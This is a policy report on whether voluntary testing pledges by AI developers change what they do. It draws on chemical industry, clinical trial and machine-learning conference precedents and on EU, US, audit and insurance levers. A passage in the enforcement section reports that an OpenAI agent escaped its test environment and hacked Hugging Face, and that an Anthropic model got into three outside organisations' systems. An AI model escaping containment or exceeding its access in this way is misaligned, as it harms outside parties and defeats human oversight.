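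Signatories of the Seoul pledge promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, with no exception for what rivals might do. But the clause that lets companies change their approach also covers this promise. A company can therefore abandon the most important part of the pledge and still follow the pledge's procedure by explaining why.

Under Anthropic's new policy, outsiders get regular risk reports and, in some cases, METR's opinion of them, so they can learn more about the company's tests. But the policy no longer includes a commitment to stop after a bad result regardless of what competitors do.

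On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists the company's voluntary actions alongside proposals for legislation.

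*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect a short delay to ruin the company. The pause also weakens the harshest interpretation of the February change, that Anthropic would never again slow down alone. But Anthropic chose when to start the pause, and without the old commitment it has more freedom to decide when to end it.

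### Which promises do companies keep?

The promises differ in how much they cost to keep, whether they had a deadline and how easily outsiders could check them. The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Promise | Cost to the company | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do (White House) | Low, and it helps sales | None | 16 of 16 companies |
| Report safety evaluations (White House) | Moderate, since results may be embarrassing | None | 5 of 16 |
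| Red-team all the listed risks (White House) | High | None | 2 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Moderate | February 2025 | 10 of 16 |
| Allow testing before release (Bletchley) | Moderate | None reported | 1 of 4 after about six months |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Very high | When safeguards fall behind | Withdrawn after 29 months |

Whether keeping a promise could hurt a company commercially has the clearest effect on whether the company keeps it. The White House commitment asked companies to report both their models' abilities and their safety evaluations. Neither part had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published the results. All 16 companies reported abilities, which helps to sell a model, but fewer than a third reported safety evaluations, which might count against it. The difference may be partly due to the expense of running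 safety evaluations, because a company that has run none has none to report. The transparency index found the same gap between capability results and risk results in 2025.

The deadline also seems to have mattered. The number of published frameworks rose from three to twelve between the Seoul summit and March 2025, but METR still counted twelve in December. If companies had been writing frameworks at their own pace, a few more would probably have appeared in those nine months. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty and had little reason to hurry.

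Making part of a promise precise helps only with that part. Anyone can tell whether a framework exists, and most signatories produced one. The contents were much harder to judge, and companies filled them with phrases that left them free to decide what to do. A more exact pledge on testing might commit a developer to give the number of questions and a margin of error for every benchmark score in its model reports, starting with the next release. That pledge would take little effort to keep and would be easy to check.

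The evidence on outside checking is thinner, because neither the White House nor the Seoul pledge provided for an outside checker. Researchers and campaigners checked compliance later, using what the companies had chosen to publish. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report on each commitment, for example six months after making it, and say what they changed because of it. Anthropic's new rules on external review go further, since a reviewer such as METR can see material that the public can't. But if a company ignores a bad test result, the reviewer can only report it, and the company has broken no commitment unless it had promised to act on the result.

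## What happened when other fields agreed on voluntary norms?

The record on AI companies' testing pledges covers only about three years. The chemical industry, medicine and academic machine learning have had voluntary norms for longer, and researchers have checked whether those norms changed what people did.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. It contained six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

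The codes set out which procedures a company should have, but not how much it should cut its pollution. One code required continuing reductions in waste, which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

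In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members. They could do so because US law made factories report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they calculated each facility's emissions as

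E = Σ (pounds of each chemical emitted ÷ that chemical's reporting threshold)

The threshold is the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each facility, the researchers then estimated what one of the same size and type would normally emit that year, and measured how far the facility's actual emissions were above or below that level.

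Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their data therefore give no sign that membership helped, though they don't prove that it slowed improvement.

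Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the same years, so anyone who looked only at that total could easily have credited Responsible Care. The programme may still have done some good that a comparison of members with non-members would miss. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards them.

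*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the general problems as adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Companies with poor records join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Once they have the label, outsiders find it harder to tell them from careful companies, and the poor performers have less reason to make an effort. All members share the benefit of a better reputation, including those that did nothing to earn it.

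King and Lenox contrast this with the US nuclear power industry, where a government regulator backed the industry's own safety institute. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them.

The chemical industry later added outside checks. In 2002 its representative told Duke's student newspaper, the Chronicle, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The new rules are evidence that the industry changed its programme,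 but not that emissions fell faster as a result. Showing that would require repeating the comparison of members and non-members for the years after verification began.

### A checklist for medical trials

Medicine's reporting checklists are a closer parallel to the reporting standards for AI evaluations, partly because they often come from Delphi studies. In the mid-1990s a group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors wrote CONSORT, a list of what the report of a randomised trial should contain. One item is allocation concealment, which means the people enrolling patients can't know which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor could steer healthier patients towards a new drug and make the drug look better than it is. Readers can't judge that risk unless the report explains how the researchers concealed the allocation.

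More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2012. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review compared journals that had endorsed CONSORT with journals that hadn't, using 27 measures of how complete a report was. The endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, and the difference was statistically significant for five of those 25.

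Allocation concealment showed the largest significant difference of any single item. The share of reports that described it adequately was 1.81 times as high in endorsing journals as in other journals (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). Reports in endorsing journals were also clearly better at explaining how the researchers had chosen the number of patients, but no better at describing the treatment.

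This is the best evidence in any of these fields that a voluntary checklist improves reporting, but it has weaknesses. None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals to endorse CONSORT at random, so the endorsers may simply have had stricter editors. Three of the review's five authors lead the CONSORT group. A journal counted as an endorser even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues couldn't find out how many journals checked whether authors had followed it. Journals that check might improve reporting by more than these averages. Even in endorsing journals, many reports remained incomplete.

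### When the technology outgrows the checklist

In 2020 a related group published CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of medical AI, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. It adds 14 items to the general checklist, such as the version of the algorithm the researchers used.

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, examined 65 trials from CONSORT-AI's first two years. The median report satisfied 90% of all the items, though only 10 of the 65 mentioned using CONSORT-AI and only three of the 52 journals recommended or required it. The older checklist, general CONSORT, may explain much of this result. Reports in journals that required it satisfied 92% of the items, compared with 82% in journals that required no checklist. As in the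 earlier review, stricter editing could explain part of that gap.

Most of those trials tested systems for tasks such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 14 items to 74 reports on generative AI, almost all of them about language models.

| What the report should state | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
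|---|---|---|
| What the AI is for, in the title or abstract | 100% | 99% |
| How the researchers obtained and selected the input data | 97% | 12% |
| How they handled poor-quality input | 63% | 0% |
| Any analysis of the AI's errors | 77% | 36% |
| Whether others can get access to the AI or its code | 42% | 42% |
| Which version of the AI they used | 20% | 23% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because Ko and colleagues counted an item only if the report answered every part of it, while Martindale and colleagues also counted items that didn't apply to a trial. But when Ko and colleagues gave partial credit, the figure for input data rose only from 12% to 46%, still far below 97%.

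Ko and colleagues argue that some CONSORT-AI items no longer fit the technology. The checklist was written for systems that process prepared data, such as scans, whose quality a researcher can specify in advance, whereas a language model receives whatever a patient types. It also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and only 27% of the reports disclosed one. A team could therefore follow the whole checklist and still leave out information that others would need to repeat the trial.

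Reports that cited CONSORT-AI met 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the other reports. Only nine reports cited it, and their authors may have been more careful to begin with. Those nine did most clearly better at describing how people used the AI and whether others could get access to it. Both groups did badly on the items that fit language models poorly, a problem that better enforcement alone would not fix.

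### Journals that refuse unregistered trials

A company can describe one trial perfectly while hiding others that failed. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit accusing it of suppressing evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Trial registration makes such concealment harder because researchers file a public record of a trial before it starts, so others can notice if the results never appear.

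Sim and Detmer noted in 2005 that even where laws required researchers to register clinical trials, compliance was incomplete. That year, leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. An editor can look up a trial in a public register within minutes, and researchers who want to publish have a strong reason to comply.

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance, so about a decade after the journals' rule, more than a third were still not registered before they began. Researchers posted summary results in the register for 46%. These figures include no comparison from before 2005, so they don't measure how much the rule achieved.

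The gap between the two percentages is consistent with the limits of the journals' power. A journal can reject a paper because the authors didn't register the trial, but it has no leverage over authors once it has published their work, or over those who never submit any. A journal article resulted from 69% of the trials, so almost a third had no published article that an editor could have checked. Posting results also takes more effort than registering a trial.

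US law now covers part of this gap. A 2007 act requires researchers to post results within 12 months of a trial's main completion date, and a 2016 rule allows fines for those who don't, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. The World Health Organization also recommends posting results, but it can't punish anyone who doesn't.

The record of British universities suggests that such advice achieves little on its own. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without results in the US register in October 2020. By the paper's count, the law required results for only four of them, though a court ruling that year extended the law to older trials, which probably raised the number. Only 26 trials, or 1.6% of those due, met the World Health Organization's standard. Some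 of the universities may have published the missing results in journals instead. Goldacre (2015) had already argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* that another statement of principle would not be enough without audits and individual accountability.

Clinical trial registration resembles the public preregistration that the Evals Consensus panel did not accept for AI evaluations, but medical journals could require registration for publication, which researchers wanted.

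### Code and checklists at machine-learning conferences

The NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019 that included a code-sharing policy, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results, and a checklist that every author had to complete. Under the code policy, the organisers would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that present experiments with a new algorithm.

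Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. ICML, a similar conference, reached 67% in 2019 by "highly" encouraging authors to share code and telling them that it would count in decisions. Both conferences had policies on sharing code, so comparing them reveals little about what would have happened without one. Pineau and colleagues, who helped run the NeurIPS reproducibility programme, say they have no conclusive evidence that it improved the quality of the research.

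Data from a longer period suggest that the programme had less effect. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, but the rise began years before any checklist. At NeurIPS, the share rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points a year before 2019 and 4.9 afterwards.

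The study tracked seven kinds of information at each of the five conferences, which gives 35 trends. After the conferences introduced checklists, 15 of these trends sped up, fewer than the roughly half expected by chance if checklists made no difference. The exception was reporting of the hardware used, which improved faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, its growth rose from 0.8 points a year to 11.7. Few authors had mentioned their hardware before, and doing so takes one sentence, so a reminder may have been all they needed.

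This method could miss some real effects. If a policy raises code sharing by ten points in one year and growth then returns to its old rate, the level stays higher but the slope before and after is the same. Reporting of a detail also can't keep rising quickly once most papers include it. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, found better reporting of several details after language technology conferences introduced a checklist in 2020, but their before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out that reporting was already improving.

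The progress on code has also proved reversible. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, including NeurIPS, where the checklist was still compulsory.

### Are the checklist answers true?

A checklist is useful only if people answer it honestly and carefully. At NeurIPS in 2019, about 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers may have missed the code in some of the rest.

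Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, checked this more directly. They took 119 questions answered "Yes" in 15 NeurIPS papers and looked in the papers for the promised information. The answers were right in 86.6% of cases, so about 16 were wrong. With so few papers, the true rate is uncertain.

The rules give authors little reason to work hard on the form. The NeurIPS instructions, which *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on another subject, happens to reprint, say that the organisers will reject any paper without the checklist. They also say that answering "No" is generally not grounds for rejection. This protects honest authors, but it means that the firm penalty applies only to leaving out the form. Authors may still feel pressure to answer "Yes", since Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more such answers had higher acceptance rates. (Better papers may also have more to say "Yes"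 to.)

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied a similar form at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference that published every accepted paper's answers. When authors answered "No" and had to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. Length is a crude measure, because a short explanation can be a good one. The 6% of checklists with contradictory answers, such as a "No" to a general question and a "Yes" to one that depended on it, are harder to excuse.

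Careful checking doesn't have to take long. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to rerun the code that calculates a paper's scores. A short script took them about five minutes and a longer one 45 minutes to an hour. Rerunning the code would catch errors in the calculation, but not forged model answers or a model tuned on the test questions.

### How well do these cases fit AI developers?

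The biggest difference is that a developer publishes its own model report, so no editor can reject it. Medical journals and NeurIPS could make demands because authors wanted to publish there. Company researchers respond to the same incentive. Most industry papers at NeurIPS in 2019 had code by the final deadline, and Coakley and colleagues found that, since 2018, papers with industry authors have usually documented their methods at least as well as academic ones. But companies choose which papers to submit and may leave out the work closest to their products, so these results don't show that they would be as open about their leading models.

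A standard for AI evaluations would also need revising much more often than CONSORT, at least for details such as elicitation and the software around an agent. Items such as the number of questions and the margin of error should last longer. CONSORT has had three revisions since 1996, most recently in 2025, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* warns that guidelines lose their value without periodic updates. The 15-year gap between the last two versions was tolerable because the logic of a randomised trial hardly changes, but CONSORT-AI was already a poor fit for the language-model trials that began to appear in 2023.

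King and Lenox explain that cooperation is easier in small groups, because a few members may gain enough from a shared good to provide it even if others don't contribute. AI has only a few leading companies, so cooperation should be easier there than in the chemical industry. But the nuclear companies, the more encouraging example, competed less than AI companies do and had a regulator watching them. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Having few companies also makes any norm harder to study, since researchers can't compare hundreds of similar developers.

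Responsible Care is the nearest match for the Frontier Model Forum. Both are industry bodies that let members decide how far to go, and Forum members disclosed no more than other companies in the 2025 transparency index. The Forum is younger and has not required its members to adopt a detailed code, so it may develop differently. Outsiders will find its effect harder to measure than Responsible Care's. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions figures that the law required from both members and non-members, whereas most studies of AI developers rely on what each company decides to publish.

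## What can turn an agreed practice into a change of conduct?

A law can force companies to report what they would rather keep private, as the American rules on toxic emissions did, and it can require practices that experts only recommend. Auditors, public rankings, shared software, customers and insurers can also lead a developer to test better, and most can do so without a law.

### Europe's demand for the state of the art

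The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation of these models. The Act doesn't define "state of the art", so a regulator deciding whether a test qualifies must look at what competent evaluators do, and at guidance from NIST or the international network, even though no legislature has voted on that guidance.

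In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing for biological risks with versions of their models that had no safety training. If the leading developers do this, a rival that tests only its public version and counts every refusal as a wrong answer would have trouble claiming that its method is state of the art.

The state of the art can also be more demanding than the consensus. The Evals Consensus panel did not agree on holdouts, but a regulator could still conclude that the best evaluators use them. One drawback is that this gives developers a reason to publish less, since publishing their best methods raises the standard for themselves as well as for their rivals.

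The Commission commissioned a Code of Practice to supply the detail that the Act lacks. It appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who led the work on the safety chapter for nine months, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website about the Act. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the whole Code, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The chairs weighed the comments and wrote the text, without the participants voting on it as a Delphi panel would.

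The European Commission (2025) released the third draft of the Code in March 2025. The chairs left out key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the reporting commitments instead. Indicators would have given a regulator numbers to check, so without them more is left to judgment. The final Code came out in July 2025. In an article about it, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

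Appendix 3 of that chapter, on evaluations, calls for valid and reproducible tests, checks on how well safeguards work, and qualified staff with enough time and computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match what a potential attacker could do. This could mean giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. The general rule in the European Commission (2025) text is that signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

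Signatories also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, who should get deep access, for instance to the model's internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer can do without them if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Since few organisations can do this work, a developer might find the second exception easy to use. The Code still requires more than the industry's own guidance, because the Frontier Model Forum leaves the whole decision to its members.

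Signing the Code is optional. The European Commission (2025) lets developers rely on the safety chapter to show that they comply with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The signatories were already more open than other companies before the Code took effect, so their later openness won't prove that the Code worked. Signing also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow through. Mistral signed, but it had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

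### The first months of enforcement

The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission got its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

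The first case resulted from accidents during testing rather than badly reported scores. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

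The case may fail because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened while the companies were testing models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the Act would govern the evaluations that support a model's release but not the dangers of running those evaluations.

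Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. In four months of enforcement, the Commission has shown that it will demand more than companies volunteer, but it has not issued a fine or publicly decided whether any company's evaluations were good enough.

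The public may also see little of any improvement. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, and most of it can stay confidential. A developer could double the size of its tests to satisfy the office without changing the model report it publishes.

### American disclosure laws and early access

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Its heavier duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

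A company could meet these duties without reporting a margin of error or the number of questions in a test. But the law forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. So a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company writes it into its framework. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may consider", wording that SaferAI's researchers already found in many frameworks.

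New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office to oversee developers. The act is due to take effect in January 2027, so it has no track record yet. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but nobody seems to have compared the model reports that companies published before and after it took effect.

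The US federal government has relied on pressure instead of a published rule. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly did not require licensing. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis from the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

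These events show that a government with enough leverage can change a release within days. They provide little evidence about evaluation norms, because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about its testing framework, according to the news site The Information. A developer can't improve its tests to meet criteria it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether the government's own tests are sound.

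### Auditors with access

An auditor can check whether a company did what it claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It recommends that audits cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, because a model can do harm before its release.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

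They recommend the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, as a minimum for all developers whose models are at most about a year behind the leading ones. The leading companies should soon reach the second, which requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. These labels would help readers as a margin of error does, because "independently audited" can describe anything from a two-day review to months inside the company.

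METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public example of what deep access can achieve. METR did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

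One estimate, based on Anthropic's capability index, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.9, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR published all of these estimates, whereas few developers publish alternative estimates for their own scores.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence and dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, partway through and before METR had reached a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues list computing power among the things auditors should be able to examine. A company that invites an auditor can withdraw a check and stop the auditor from publishing what it saw, and AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard on independence, gives the auditor no power to refuse.

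The audit's effect is easiest to look for in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey the section relied on had problems with sample size and question framing. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

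On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing makes it plausible that METR had some influence. But Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and a company selling shares has its own legal reasons to be careful about such statements. The case is encouraging but doesn't prove that the audit changed the company's mind.

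A dispute between Anthropic and a UK member of parliament shows how hard it is for others to check METR's work. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

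Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable argument against publishing the missing material, but a much weaker argument against showing it to a committee that agrees to keep it secret. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing summaries and giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

Demand for such work is growing. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would exclude an evaluator whose other business of this kind is significant.

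The supply of auditors is a harder problem. METR's assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks and answered one main question about one company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four areas of risk. At METR's rate, one round of audits at five companies would take about 550 person-weeks, or eleven to twelve people working full-time for a year. The industry could afford this, but the estimate leaves out repeat audits after each new model, and few people have the skills. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one for American accounting firms.

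### Naming companies in public

A company that comes last in a published comparison may improve its product to avoid losing customers or being embarrassed again. Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 audit of face recognition software remains the best evidence for this, because it also tested companies that the first audit had not named. Buolamwini and Gebru, who ran the first audit, had sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii before publishing them. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whose gender each system got wrong.

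| Company | In the first audit? | Error in 2017 | Error in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

The average error of the three named companies fell from 30% to about 8%. The two newcomers averaged 27%, close to the others' original average. The difference was large, even though the audit had no legal force and cost the companies nothing.

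Both audits used the same set of photographs, so the named companies may have tuned their systems for that kind of picture. The auditors' task was also unusually simple, because anyone with an account could send a photograph to the software and see whether the answer was right. Tests for dangerous capabilities may need a version of the model without safeguards, weeks of elicitation and questions that nobody can publish, so an outsider can seldom produce as clear a comparison.

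No newer study seems to have repeated the design for AI evaluations. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest, but an earlier scoring there seemed to make little lasting difference. Rankings of disclosure may also have less effect than rankings of performance. A buyer who learns that a face recognition system fails for a third of darker-skinned women has a reason to choose another product, but few buyers will switch because a developer didn't report a temperature setting.

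### Good practice as the default setting

Software can make a practice automatic. Inspect, the free test package that UK AISI built, saves a log of each run with the model's name, the settings and the full exchange. Its standard scoring functions calculate a standard error alongside the average. An engineer who uses Inspect gets the log and the standard error without having read any guidance, and would have to make an effort to avoid them.

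This suits practices that developers skip out of haste or habit. Most entries that Reuel and colleagues audited lacked the temperature setting, even though the test software usually has it in memory. The conference checklists are indirect evidence that convenience matters, since their clearest effect was on hardware reporting, which is easy to do.

Nobody seems to have checked whether developers publish more complete results after adopting Inspect, which would be better evidence of its effect. Readers don't benefit from a log that stays on a company's server, and a communications team can remove an error bar that the software calculated. The software also can't choose a sensible construct to measure or decide that a safety test needs a stricter pass mark.

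Defaults can also spread mistakes, since a scoring error in a popular package can affect everyone who uses it, as the faulty test of social bias showed. If most evaluators used one package, their results would agree more often, but some of that agreement would come from shared errors. Evaluators could reduce this risk by rerunning a few important tests in a second package, as the government institutes did in their first joint exercise.

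### Customers and insurers

A large customer can make a practice a condition of sale, much as medical journals made trial registration a condition of publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with stricter ones for health and defence. In a modest version of this, the White House budget office told US federal agencies in December 2025 to obtain documents such as model cards from companies that sell them language models. A hospital group or bank could ask bidders for more, such as the number of test questions and a confidence interval for every score they report.

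A purchasing rule works only if the developer needs the customer, and one hospital has little influence over a company with customers around the world. Buyers also care mostly about whether a product works for them, so they have less reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could misuse the same model to make a weapon. Governments have more reason to require such tests when they buy, because they have to deal with the consequences of misuse.

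Insurers could reward good testing with lower premiums. A hypothetical company with a 2% chance each year of an AI failure costing €50 million has an expected loss of €1 million a year. If better evaluations halved that chance, an insurer could cut the annual premium by up to €500,000, and the company would gain if the testing cost less than the reduction.

To offer such a discount, the insurer would have to know that better evaluations halve the chance of a claim. Nobody has that evidence, partly because there have been few claims to study. Without it, an insurer may prefer not to cover the risk at all. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments to decide whether policies may exclude AI risks, and urge governments to answer quickly. They also want governments to require the AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover.

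Insurance is also least useful for the largest dangers. An insurer whose policy pays at most €100 million loses the same amount whether a failure costs €100 million or €100 billion. Evaluations of catastrophic misuse would therefore affect premiums much less than tests for everyday errors. As with purchasing, there seems to be no study of whether insurers' demands have changed how a developer evaluates a model.

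### Do voluntary norms prepare the way for law or postpone it?

People who defend voluntary norms as a first step assume that legislators don't know enough to write good testing rules on their own. Companies and evaluators can try out a practice, drop what fails and leave a regulator with something that works. Companies will also resist a rule less if they already follow it.

The European Code gives this view some support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what companies had already published. For most of the measures, it found matching text in documents from at least five companies, so the drafters didn't have to invent most of their rules. The think tank interface (2025) likewise describes the Code as the latest step after the international summits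 and the Seoul pledges.

The influence has since run in the other direction too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's policy might look like, and METR based it mainly on the Code, with further material from SB 53 and from the common elements of existing company policies. A developer that starts from this example will write voluntary text that already resembles the law. (METR warns that it doesn't consider the example state of the art.)

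However, the mapping counts passages in documents, and the initiative stresses that these passages don't show legal compliance. The pledges also didn't bring about the European AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. Voluntary work seems instead to have shaped the law's details.

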